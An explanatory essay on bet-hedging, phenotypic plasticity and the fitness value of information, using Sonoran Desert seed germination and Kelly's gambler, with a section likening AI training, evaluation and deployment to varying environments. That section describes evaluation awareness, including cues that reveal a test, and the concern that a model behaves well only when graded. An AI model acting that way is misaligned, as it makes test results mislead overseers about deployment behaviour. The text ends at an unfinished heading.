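# When sensing the context pays off, for organisms and for AI models in training

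## What can an adaptive system do when its surroundings keep changing?

*Pectocarya recurvata*, the curvenut combseed, is a small flowering plant of the Sonoran Desert, in the south-western United States and north-western Mexico. It is a winter annual, meaning each plant lives for a single cool season. *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals* (Gremer, Kimball and Venable, 2016) describes the seasonal timing of the combseed and eleven other species at a site in Tucson, Arizona. The seeds germinate after autumn and winter rains, usually between October and January. The plants flower in early spring and die before the heat and drought of May, so only seeds survive from one year to the next.

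A seed that germinates cannot return to the relative safety of the soil. If more rain comes, the seedling may grow and produce many seeds, but if the season turns dry, it may produce none. A seed that stays dormant avoids that risk, but it may die in the ground before the next autumn, and in a good year it misses the chance to reproduce. Rainfall in semi-arid climates is sporadic, so the water available now is a poor indicator of how much will follow, as Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024) point out in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*.

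Biologists call this the problem of adaptation to a varying environment, and they have a quantitative theory of it. The problem arises not just in plants but wherever a process adjusts a system to surroundings that keep changing. Natural selection is one such process, and training an artificial intelligence (AI) model is another. A model's conditions change as developers train it, test it and then release it to the public.

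### Four responses, and a slow fifth

A *phenotype* is the form or behaviour an organism shows, as distinct from its genes. It includes whether a seed germinates this autumn as well as the shape of the leaves it may later grow. The *environment* is everything outside the organism that affects how well a phenotype does. For the combseed, we need to consider only two environments, a wet season and a dry one, and ask what a lineage (a plant and its descendants) could do about them.

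A plant could specialise in wet seasons. All its seeds would germinate at the first good rain and grow into fast, thirsty plants, which do very well in wet seasons and badly in dry ones. Or it could be a *generalist*, with a single phenotype that does tolerably in both, such as a slow, drought-hardy plant that leaves a few seeds in almost any year but never a great many. *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (2017) treats being a generalist as the simplest strategy open to an individual. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* (Scheiner, 2014) reports that biologists long expected a varying environment to produce either several genotypes, each specialised for its own conditions, or one generalist. Two other possibilities received serious attention only in the 1980s.

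One option is *bet-hedging*, which means accepting a lower average success in return for less variation between generations. Some of the combseed's seeds germinate in a given autumn and the rest stay dormant in the soil, although nothing in their surroundings distinguishes the two groups. The dormant seeds miss an opportunity in a wet year, but they may be the only ones left after a drought. The usual measure of this hedge is the germination fraction, the share of living seeds that germinate in one year. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (Cuello, Gremer and colleagues, 2019) writes it as *g*. Each seed germinates with probability *g* and stays dormant with probability 1 − *g*, and a dormant seed has some chance of surviving to the next autumn, when the same probabilities apply. At *g* = 1 every seed germinates and there is no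 hedge, while a lower *g* leaves more seeds dormant. A lower average can be worth accepting because populations grow by multiplication.

Under bet-hedging, parents pass on the odds of each phenotype to their offspring. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulate a population with two phenotypes, A and B. Every individual inherits a probability of producing A-type offspring, and each newborn gets its phenotype by a draw from those odds and keeps it for life. Other models let individuals change type during life at a rate that does not depend on the environment, which is called *random switching* and is common in microbes. For example, a few cells in a genetically uniform colony of bacteria enter a slow-growing state in which antibiotics do not kill them, and later return to normal growth,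 whether or not an antibiotic is present.

Some biologists call a generalist a "conservative" bet-hedger, since it too may give up average success for steadiness, and reserve "diversified" bet-hedging for a lineage that produces several types. Scheiner doesn't call generalists bet-hedgers, and there is good reason to follow him, because a generalist shows one phenotype everywhere, while a bet-hedging lineage, in the usual sense, shows several at once.

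Unlike these responses, *sensing* requires information about the season. A system senses when it detects a cue about present or coming conditions and changes its behaviour or form accordingly. Biologists call the response phenotypic plasticity, which *Beyond Resistance* (Rapacka-Zdonczyk, 2026) defines as the capacity of one genotype to express several phenotypes in response to environmental cues. A seed coat that gave way only after a long soaking would be a simple sensor if long soakings tended to come in wet seasons. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (Yang, Kocher and Dill, 2025) compares the strategies that work without sensing to a jacket that suits most weather, and sensing to a change of outfit.

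A sensing organism can be described by a rule that connects cue to phenotype, known as a reaction norm. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, use the plainest possible version. Their simulated organisms carry some amount of insulation against heat and cold, *I*, and receive a cue, *C*, about the temperature to come. The rule is

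*I* = *I*₀ + *b* × *C*,

where *I*₀ is a baseline and *b* is the weight that the organism's genes give to the cue. With *b* at zero the organism ignores the cue and has the same insulation always. The larger *b* is, the more its form follows the signal. Both *I*₀ and *b* are heritable, so selection can act on the sensitivity itself. Some of the organisms apply the rule once, during development, and live with the result; others go on adjusting. Germination is of the first sort, since a seedling cannot turn back into a seed. Sensing also has a price in this model. A plastic individual pays a fixed cost for the capacity, and a further one each time it readjusts as an adult.

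An adaptive system can combine sensing and hedging. Suppose heavy October rain makes a wet season more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A plant might let most of its seeds germinate after such a rain and hold back the rest. Gremer and colleagues call this an integrated strategy.

A lineage can also keep up more slowly, through genetic change. When most years become dry, drought-hardy plants produce a larger share of each generation, so the typical plant becomes hardier even though no individual has responded to the drought. This is commonly called adaptive tracking, the term Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) use in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*. They note that it takes several generations, so it can lag behind the conditions it follows. (Yang and colleagues use "tracking" alone to mean sensing.) Genetic change suits an environment that drifts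 over many lifetimes, but it can do little to help when a dry winter follows a wet one.

### Cues, entropy and mutual information

A *cue* is anything observable that is statistically related to the environment. It need not cause or resemble the conditions it predicts. In temperate regions, day length is a good cue to the temperature of the coming weeks, so a plant that responds to day length is responding indirectly to the season. Botero and colleagues, who give the day-length example, grade predictability from 0, where cue and later temperature are unrelated, to 1, where they correspond perfectly. Information theory has a more general scale, which a coin can illustrate.

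Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. The uncertainty about which side is up has a standard measure, *entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, *p* is the probability of each, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the fair coin, *H* is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½), which is ln 2, or about 0.69. The unit is the *nat*; with base-2 logarithms, the same quantity is one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats, lower than the fair coin's because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

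Now somebody looks under the cup at the fair coin and calls out a side, and is right nine times in ten whichever side is up. After a call of "heads" the probability of heads is 0.9, and the entropy still left is that of the nine-in-ten coin, 0.33 nats. The call has removed 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37 nats. That reduction, averaged over the possible calls, is the *mutual information* between the call and the coin:

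mutual information = entropy before the cue − average entropy after it.

A caller who is right half the time provides no information, one who is right three times in four provides 0.13 nats, and one who is right nine times in ten removes only slightly more than half of the uncertainty. Information therefore does not rise in proportion to accuracy. A caller who is always wrong provides the full 0.69 nats to any listener who has noticed the habit, since mutual information measures how closely calls and outcomes are related, whether or not the calls are correct. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the outcome, so no caller can provide information about a coin with two heads.

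For the combseed, the coin is the season and the call is the October rain.

Mutual information does not measure usefulness. A seed might respond to a chemical trace in the soil that was closely related to last year's temperature but had no bearing on the seed's survival. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, identify the useful part with a thought experiment that modellers can run on a computer. The modellers scramble part of the relation between an organism and its environment, leave everything else alone, and check whether the organism is less able to stay alive. The paper uses the term "semantic information" for the part of the mutual information that affects survival in this test.

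### How developers train, test and release an AI model

The AI models discussed here are mainly large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each has a fixed design and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. To write, it picks a fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

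In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. An algorithm runs it over an enormous collection of documents, repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the fragment that came next. Nobody has to supply the answers, because the documents contain them. The documents also contain a good deal about AI, including how companies build language models, how researchers test them, and what people complain about in them.

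*Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards and adjusts the model's behaviour. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether some code runs, or a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Training with the second kind of grader is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's way of behaving is called its *policy*, written π(*y* | *x*), the probability of output *y* given input *x*. Training pushes the model towards policies with a high average reward on the training inputs.

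The input *x* contains everything the model receives, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, any files, and the results of any programs the model has run. Any cues the model has about its circumstances are in *x*, and the policy may or may not depend on them.

In *evaluation*, developers or outside researchers give the model tasks and record what it does, to learn how capable it is and whether it behaves badly. The test itself doesn't change the weights. *Deployment* is use by real users. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes for simplicity that training stops before deployment begins. In practice, a developer may train the next version on conversations with the last one, or go back to training after a bad test result. The distinction still holds at any given moment, because an attempt is training if its score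 will change the weights.

*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of itself and its current circumstances, including whether somebody is training, testing or using it. Ngo and colleagues, who take the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describe it as the skill of identifying which of the model's general knowledge applies to itself and its setting, and using that knowledge to choose actions. They say models can have this skill to different degrees, and that a model with a high degree of it would know how its supervisors will respond to its behaviour, what algorithms and data probably went into its training, and what interface it is acting through. They add that researchers can test for the skill by looking at behaviour, and that it is unrelated to consciousness in the philosophical sense.

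*Evaluation awareness* is the part of situational awareness that concerns recognising a test. The cues might be quite ordinary, such as a company with an implausible name or a folder that holds exactly the incriminating email the scenario requires. In the coin analogy, the hidden side is "test" or "real use", and we can ask how many nats of information about it the input supplies and how many of those the model picks up.

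Sensing requires a system to change its behaviour in response to the cues it picks up. A model might distinguish tests from real use perfectly well and still behave identically in both. It has a *context-dependent policy* only if its behaviour varies with the context it infers it is in. Most context-dependence is harmless, and much of it is intended, as when a good assistant answers a child and an engineer differently. Safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well only when it detects a grader, because test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

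The plant's options have counterparts in AI models. A policy fitted closely to one kind of grader is a specialist, and one that behaves acceptably in the same way everywhere is a generalist. A model whose outputs vary at random, whatever the context, at least looks like a hedger. A context-dependent policy is the counterpart of plasticity. In both cases an outside process, selection or a training algorithm, keeps what has done well and discards the rest, and the system may or may not end up with a sensor. We can therefore ask of both when that process rewards a system for finding out where it is. Every season, wet or dry, adds to the combseed's lineage or subtracts from it. A model of the kind Ngo and colleagues describe receives reward only during training, and none in deployment, which is the context people most want to know about.

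## Why does natural selection sometimes favour hedging over the best average bet?

Each year's seeds in a plant lineage come from whatever survived the year before, so the lineage's size after many years depends on the product of its yearly growth factors, not their sum. *Adaptive noise* (Viney and Reece, 2013) illustrates this with two lineages. Lineage A multiplies by 10, 30, 50 and 30 in four successive generations, and lineage B by 15, 29, 42 and 29. A has the higher average, 30 against 28.75, but it ends with 450,000 descendants for each founder, while B ends with about 530,000. A finishes behind because its growth factor in the first generation was a third lower than B's, which outweighed its advantage in the other three.

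The right average for factors that multiply is the *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of *n* factors. It is 25.9 for A and 27.0 for B. Biologists call a type's growth factor its fitness, so they call this average geometric mean fitness. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average logarithm of the yearly factors, which is the lineage's long-term growth rate. A year that doubles a lineage and a year that halves it cancel out (ln 2 + ln ½ = 0), although the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 2 and ½ is 1.25. A single year with a factor of zero wipes out the lineage and makes the geometric mean zero.

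Selection favours a high average logarithm even though every plant is just leaving as many seeds as it can. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, explain this by asking which genotype ends up ahead in most long sequences of years. In almost all such sequences, good and bad years occur roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so the genotype with the highest average logarithm outgrows the others. The genotype with the highest arithmetic mean may have that mean only because of a few extraordinarily lucky sequences.

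### Cohen's seeds

In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen (1966) applied this reasoning to annual plants and derived the fraction of seeds germinating each year that gives the fastest long-term growth. Biologists usually trace the term "bet-hedging" to a 1974 note by Slatkin.

In a simple version of the model, good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that germinates leaves 5 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed always survives. If a fraction *g* of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the lineage by (1 − *g*) + 5*g*, or 1 + 4*g*. A bad year leaves only the dormant seeds and multiplies it by 1 − *g*. The long-term growth rate is

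½ ln(1 + 4*g*) + ½ ln(1 − *g*).

The gain in good years from germinating slightly more seeds offsets the loss in bad years at the maximum. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4/(1 + 4*g*) = 1/(1 − *g*), so 8*g* = 3 and *g* = 0.375. The lineage then multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones. Over one good year and one bad year, it multiplies by 1.5625, which is equivalent to 1.25 a year.

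| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-term factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.375 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

In the table, the arithmetic mean rises with the germination fraction. At a fraction of 0.75 the mean is above 2, yet the lineage does not grow in the long run, and at higher fractions it shrinks. Germinating every seed gives the highest mean, 2.5, but the lineage goes extinct in the first bad year. Over ten years, that policy produces an expected total of about 9,500 seeds for each founding seed. This average comes entirely from the one sequence in 1,024 that has ten good years in a row, in which each founder leaves nearly ten million seeds. In the other 1,023 sequences, it leaves none.

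Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, give the general solution for plants whose seedlings all fail in bad years:

best *g* = (*pY* − *V*) / (*Y* − *V*),

where *p* is the frequency of good years, *Y* the yield of a germinated seed in a good year, and *V* the chance that a dormant seed survives the year. If *p* falls below *V*/*Y*, one year in five in our example, no seed should germinate. As *Y* grows, the best fraction approaches *p* but never passes it. With even odds, a plant whose seedlings left a million seeds in a good year should still keep at least half its seeds in the ground. A cue about the coming season would change the calculation, but these seeds have none.

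A high geometric mean predicts which lineage prevails in a large population over a long time, but the chance of surviving to a particular date can also depend on other things, such as how much growth fluctuates. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. In one set of runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95, so that every population would eventually die out, and varied how widely growth fluctuated. The more variable populations were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, presumably because only a run of good years could keep any of them going that long.

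### One safe form, or several risky ones

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, work through an example that Seger and Brockmann devised in 1987. Wet and dry years are equally likely. A wet-year specialist has a fitness of 1 in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones, and a dry-year specialist has a fitness of 1 in dry years and 0.58 in wet ones. A generalist has a fitness of 0.785 every year. Its arithmetic mean fitness is slightly lower than the specialists' (0.80 and 0.79), but its geometric mean, also 0.785, is higher than theirs (0.775 and 0.762), so it would replace either of them.

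A fourth genotype would replace all three. Each of its offspring becomes a dry-year specialist with probability 0.44 and a wet-year specialist otherwise, whatever the weather. Its geometric mean is 0.795.

The generalist is the conservative bet-hedger here and the fourth genotype the diversified one, and they achieve their steadiness differently. Every generalist plant has a steady life. The diversified genotype's plants are specialists with good and bad years of their own, but they don't all have them at the same time. An approximation that Starrfelt and Kokko derive puts both routes in one line:

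geometric mean ≈ *μ* − *ρσ*² / (2*μ*).

Here *μ* is the arithmetic mean, *σ*² is the variance in an individual's success, and *ρ* is the correlation between individuals of the same genotype. Conservative hedging lowers *σ*² and diversified hedging lowers *ρ*. Some strategies lower both, which is why Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two as ends of a continuum. The formula holds only for modest variation. For the plant that germinates every seed, it gives 1.25, but the true value is zero.

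Neither a single generalist nor a mixture of specialists is better in general. In the rainfall example, a generalist with a fitness of 0.796 in every year would have beaten the mixture. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain the choice by trade-offs between conditions. A single generalist is best where intermediate forms do fairly well in all conditions, but a mixture of specialists can do better where intermediate forms do poorly in all of them.

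### Shared and individual risk

The correlation *ρ* depends on the kind of risk. *Shared risk* strikes all members of a lineage at once, and *individual risk* strikes them independently. *The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2005) calls these aggregate risk, such as drought, and idiosyncratic risk, such as predation on a herd.

Suppose the seeds in Cohen's model face only individual risk. Half the patches of ground are good every year, and each seedling has an independent, even chance of landing in one. A seed that germinates still leaves 5 seeds or none with equal probability. But in a large population, about half the seedlings succeed every year, so a lineage that germinates a fraction *g* of its seeds multiplies by (1 − *g*) + 2.5*g*, or 1 + 1.5*g*, each year. The best policy is to germinate every seed, which gives a yearly growth factor of 2.5. Hedging with *g* at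 0.375, the best policy under shared risk, gives only 1.56.

Starrfelt and Kokko make the same point with a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or one egg in each of two nests. Each nest floods with probability one half, independently of the others. Using two nests makes her own success less variable, but it gives no advantage in a large population, where the broods that some one-nest mothers lose are balanced by the broods of others that survive. If building a second nest even slightly reduced a mother's expected number of offspring, selection would oppose it.

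Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated a population of 5,000 individuals that could take a safe payoff of 1.8 or a risky one of either 0.2 or 3.8, which averages 2. When individuals made one choice per lifetime and all the risk-takers had the same luck, the population evolved towards the safe option. When their luck was independent or only weakly correlated, the risky option spread instead, even though it left about half the population with hardly any offspring. With ten choices per lifetime, the risky option evolved at every level of correlation. Payoffs within a lifetime add up before reproduction multiplies them, so good draws can make up for bad ones. The usual objective in reinforcement learning, average reward, is also additive and gives hedging no advantage.

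Most real environments combine the two risks. Starrfelt and Kokko modify their rainfall example so that a dry year leaves a quarter of the sites wet, and a wet year leaves a quarter of them dry. The correlation in fitness between plants of the same specialist type falls from 1 to ¼. Producing both types is still the best strategy, but the best share of dry-year specialists drops from 0.44 to about 0.30, closer to producing only the wet-year type, which has the higher arithmetic mean fitness.

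### The range of odds in which hedging pays

Even under shared risk, hedging is not always best. Bergstrom and Lachmann consider two environments and two phenotypes, each suited to one of them. A phenotype in its own environment has a fitness of 1. Phenotype 2 has a fitness of *a* in environment 1, phenotype 1 has a fitness of *b* in environment 2, and *p* is the probability of environment 1. Producing both phenotypes gives the fastest growth only when

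*a*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*) < *p* < (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*).

Below this range every offspring should be phenotype 2, and above it every offspring should be phenotype 1. With *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.35, the range runs from about 0.55 to 0.84. At *p* = 0.7 the best lineage makes about 52% of its offspring phenotype 1. At *p* = 0.5, where the environment is most uncertain, it doesn't hedge, because phenotype 2 loses so much less from a mismatch that mixing in phenotype 1 would slow growth. Outside the range, the formula for the best mixture gives a negative share of one phenotype. Bergstrom and Lachmann remark that a gambler may be able to do the equivalent by betting against a horse, but a plant can't produce a negative number of seeds.

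The range of odds at which hedging is best widens as mismatches become more harmful. When mismatches are fatal (*a* and *b* are both zero), hedging is best at all odds short of certainty, and the best share of each phenotype equals the probability of its environment. Cohen's seeds are an intermediate case, because a dormant seed survives a good year but a seedling dies in a bad one. In the example above, hedging is best when more than a fifth of years, but not all, are good.

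Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues find a similar limit in a model of tadpoles in temporary ponds. A tadpole that takes longer to turn into a frog becomes a larger and fitter frog, unless its pond dries up first. The best hedge mixes tadpoles that change at 34 days with others that change at 48, and it beats any single timing only if fewer than 38% of years are dry. As the frequency of dry years rises from zero to 38%, the best share of fast tadpoles climbs steadily from none to all. A fixed fitness penalty for being able to produce both types lowers the limit to 25% in one example. If drying times vary enough between ponds in the same year, wet and dry years overlap and tadpoles with intermediate timing do tolerably in both, so a single timing is best however often droughts occur.

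### Variation alone does not prove hedging

A plant whose seeds germinate in different years, or a frog that spreads its eggs over several ponds, is hedging only if the variation steadies the genotype's success but lowers its average. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen complain that researchers invoke diversified hedging for almost any variation they observe, without checking for this trade-off. Spreading offspring out may instead keep siblings from competing with each other. In one frog species that Starrfelt and Kokko discuss, females that spawned in several nests had more surviving offspring on average, so hedging isn't needed to explain why they spread their eggs.

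Cautious behaviour can also be mistaken for hedging. A small bird that puts on extra fat before a winter night is slower to escape predators but less likely to starve. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, call this insurance. If the extra fat raises the bird's average success, ordinary selection for the best average explains it. Caution counts as conservative hedging only when it exceeds the level that gives the best average, so that it lowers average success but makes the lineage's success vary less between generations.

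The variation may not come from a single genotype. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* points out that it is hard to tell whether diverse individuals share a genome that randomises their form or carry different genes. Some variation between genetically identical individuals is also probably unavoidable, because development depends partly on chance events among small numbers of molecules.

Viney and Reece conclude that rigorous proof of hedging, which requires measuring fitness over many generations, "is often wanting". Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues propose comparing similar populations that live with different degrees of environmental uncertainty, to see whether the amount of diversity in each matches the theory's prediction for its conditions.

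## How much is a cue worth to a growing population?

Without a cue, Cohen's seeds can multiply by at most 1.25 a year. Suppose October rain predicts the season correctly 80% of the time, in both good and bad years. The probability of a good year is then 0.8 after heavy rain and 0.2 after light rain. The *value of information* is the best result achievable with a cue minus the best achievable without it, so it depends on which result we measure.

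Decision theorists value a cue by how much it raises the average payoff. Without the cue, the highest average is 2.5, from germinating every seed. After heavy rain, germinating is still better than dormancy and yields 4 on average (0.8 × 5). After light rain, a germinating seed yields 1 on average (0.2 × 5), the same as a dormant one. The best average with the cue is therefore still 2.5, halfway between 4 and 1. By this measure the cue is worth nothing, because no choice beats germinating every seed, whatever the rain.

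The other measure is the gain in long-term growth rate, which biologists call the *fitness value of information*. Bergstrom and Lachmann define it as the greatest cost in fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the ability to obtain the information. Cohen's formula gives the best germination fraction after each kind of rain if we put in the updated probability of a good year. The fraction is (0.8 × 5 − 1)/4, or 0.75, after heavy rain and (0.2 × 5 − 1)/4, or 0, after light rain. With three-quarters of its seeds germinating, the lineage multiplies by 4 if the year is good and by 0.25 if it is bad. With none germinating, it stays the same size. Its long-term growth rate is

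½ (0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln 0.25) = 0.416,

against ln 1.25, or 0.223, without the cue. The cue is worth 0.193 nats, enough to make the lineage grow by a further 21% every year.

The mutual information between the rain and the season is also 0.193 nats. The two figures are exactly equal, even though mutual information is defined without reference to seeds or yields. The explanation comes from a paper about gambling.

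### Kelly's gambler

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before they are widely known. The teams are evenly matched, and a winning bet doubles the stake. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler can bet everything on each game and double the money every time.

Suppose instead that the wire is right with probability *q*. Like germinating every seed, staking everything gives the highest expected result but eventually ends in ruin. Kelly therefore considered a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction *f* of the capital on each game. The capital's long-term growth rate is

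*q* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*),

and it is highest when *f* = 2*q* − 1. For a wire that is right 80% of the time, the gambler should stake 60% of the capital, which then grows by 0.193 nats per game. In general the highest rate is ln 2 + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), which is the mutual information between the message and the result.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already shown that this quantity limits how fast a noisy channel can carry messages, provided the sender encodes them suitably. Kelly's gambler uses no code, yet the same quantity appears as a rate of growth.

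The result depends on the gambler reinvesting the winnings. Kelly describes a man whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest what he wins. He should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, so a tip is worth what it adds to his average payoff.

### Why the payoffs drop out

In the biological version of Kelly's problem, offspring take the place of money and phenotypes take the place of bets. Suppose there are two environments, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and a phenotype suited to each. An individual with the right phenotype leaves *w*₁ offspring in environment 1 or *w*₂ in environment 2, and an individual with the wrong one dies. If a lineage gives a fraction *x* of its members phenotype 1, its long-term growth rate is

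*p* ln(*w*₁*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*w*₂(1 − *x*)).

We can separate the payoffs from the choice of *x*:

[*p* ln *w*₁ + (1 − *p*) ln *w*₂] + [*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*)].

The first bracket is the growth rate of a lineage that always has the right phenotype. The second bracket is highest at *x* = *p*, which is the best hedge when mismatches are fatal, and its value there is minus the entropy of the environment. The best uninformed lineage therefore grows more slowly than a perfectly informed one by exactly this entropy.

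With a cue, the same reasoning applies after each signal, with the updated probabilities in place of *p* and 1 − *p*. The shortfall is now the average entropy that remains after the cue. The first bracket is the same with and without the cue, so subtracting one growth rate from the other cancels it and leaves the reduction in entropy, which is the mutual information. So multiplying *w*₁ by ten would make both lineages grow faster by the same amount and leave the value of the cue unchanged.

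Bergstrom and Lachmann consider ten equally likely environments, each fatal to all but one phenotype. An uninformed lineage spreads its members over all ten phenotypes, and a tenth of them survive. If a cue narrows the possibilities to five, the lineage can spread its members over five phenotypes, and a fifth survive. The cue halves the number of possibilities and doubles the number of survivors, so the information and the gain in growth are both ln 2.

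Mutual information usually doesn't reflect whether the information is useful. In this model, though, each environment favors a different phenotype, so all information about the environment is relevant. If we also distinguished between environments that favor the same phenotype, the mutual information could overstate the value of a cue.

A lineage gets the full value of a cue only if it responds in the right proportions. Where mistakes are fatal, a lineage that commits all its members to an imperfect cue dies out the first time the cue is wrong. *Asymptotic Cellular Growth Rate as the Effective Information Utilization Rate* (2013) describes growth in terms of the sensor's information rate minus an "information dissipation rate", the part the cells fail to use. If the lineage in Cohen's seed example responded to the 80% cue as though it were 95% accurate, it would germinate 94% of its seeds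 after heavy rain, and the gain would fall from 0.193 to 0.123 nats. If it treated the cue as 99% accurate, it would grow more slowly than a lineage with no cue.

### When mistakes are survivable

Cohen's seeds do not quite fit this model, because a dormant seed survives a good year. The gain in growth still equals the mutual information for cues up to 80% accurate, but falls below it for more accurate cues.

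| Accuracy of the cue | Best fraction germinating after heavy rain | After light rain | Gain in best average yield | Gain in growth rate (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.875 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.693 |

With a perfect cue, the lineage multiplies by 5 in good years and keeps its size in bad ones, so its long-term growth factor is 2.236 a year, compared with 1.25 without the cue. The gain is ln(2.236/1.25), or 0.58 nats a year, which is less than the 0.69 nats of uncertainty that the cue removes, even though that is all the uncertainty there is.

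Bergstrom and Lachmann, in a 2010 paper with Donaldson-Matasci, explain the shortfall by treating each real phenotype as a mixture of hypothetical extreme phenotypes, each of which thrives in one environment and dies in every other. A germinating seed is already extreme, with 5 descendants in a good year and none in a bad one. The other extreme phenotype would leave 1.25 descendants in a bad year and none in a good one. A dormant seed leaves 1 descendant in either kind of year, the same as a mixture of one-fifth of the first phenotype and four-fifths of the second, since 0.2 × 5 and 0.8 × 1.25 both equal 1.

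Any mix of germinating and dormant seeds is therefore equivalent to dividing bets between the two extremists, so Kelly's reasoning applies. Without a cue, the best lineage germinates 0.375 of its seeds. Its effective bet on a good year is 0.375 plus a fifth of the remaining 0.625, or 0.5, which is the probability of a good year.

However, the effective bet on a good year cannot fall below 0.2, its level when every seed is dormant. With the 80% cue, the best bets are 0.8 and 0.2, and the lineage can just manage the lower one. With a perfect cue, the best bet before a bad year is zero, which would require germinating an impossible −25% of the seeds. If the lineage could do that, it would multiply by 1.25 in bad years and the cue would be worth the full 0.69 nats.

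The value of a shared cue can be less than the mutual information but cannot exceed it, whatever the payoffs. To see why for a perfect cue, suppose lineage A has the cue and lineage B does not. B gives half its seeds the response that A uses before good years and the other half the response that A uses before bad years. Every year, half of B's seeds do what A's seeds do, and at worst the rest die. B's growth factor is therefore always at least half of A's, so the cue cannot be worth more than ln 2, the entropy of the season.

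The 2010 paper extends the proof to imperfect cues. An uninformed lineage can always produce phenotypes in the same overall proportions as an informed one. Its bets then match the overall odds at least as well as the informed lineage's bets match the odds after each cue, because averaging over the cues can't move bets further from the odds. Limits on what the organism can bet therefore slow the informed lineage's growth at least as much as the uninformed lineage's, so they can reduce the value of the cue but never increase it.

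A cue can carry information and still have no value to a growing population. If only one year in ten were good, Cohen's seeds should all stay dormant. A cue that was right two-thirds of the time would carry 0.02 nats of information, but it would raise the probability of a good year to 0.18 at most. That is still below the one-in-five threshold for germinating any seeds, so they should all stay dormant with or without the cue. Nemenman (2011), in *Information theory and adaptation*, adds that the maximum advantage must also be discounted for the delay in obtaining the information and the resources used to obtain it.

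### Diminishing returns

In the table, the gain per nat is constant up to 80% accuracy and declines above that. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, find a much steeper decline. In their model, the environment switches at random between two states, individuals switch between two phenotypes at rates that may depend on the environment, and the fitter phenotype multiplies faster. They take the population's average growth rate, subtract what it would be if the same mix of phenotypes were independent of the environment, and express the result as a share of the largest possible gain.

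In the symmetric version of the model, a population whose phenotypes match the environment 80% of the time has 28% of the available information but gets 60% of the available gain. The marginal value of information starts out infinite and falls as the match improves, but stays above zero until the match is perfect. This is because the gain is proportional to how far the match rate exceeds the 50% expected by chance, while a small excess requires information roughly proportional to its square.

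The finding is compatible with Kelly's result because the two measure different things. Chatterjee and colleagues compare the population with a shuffled copy of itself, whereas the fitness value of information is measured against the best possible hedger. Their mutual information is between environment and phenotype, and selection produces some of it by multiplying the fitter type. Their result also assumes that the overall proportions of environments and phenotypes stay fixed. When they made stress deadlier in a model of dormant and growing cells, those proportions changed, and information rose steadily while the scaled gain rose to a peak and then fell.

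More information therefore reliably means a larger gain only when other things are equal. If a lineage hedges both with and without the cue, and all its members receive the same signal, each additional nat of information adds one nat of growth.

### When each seed has its own cue

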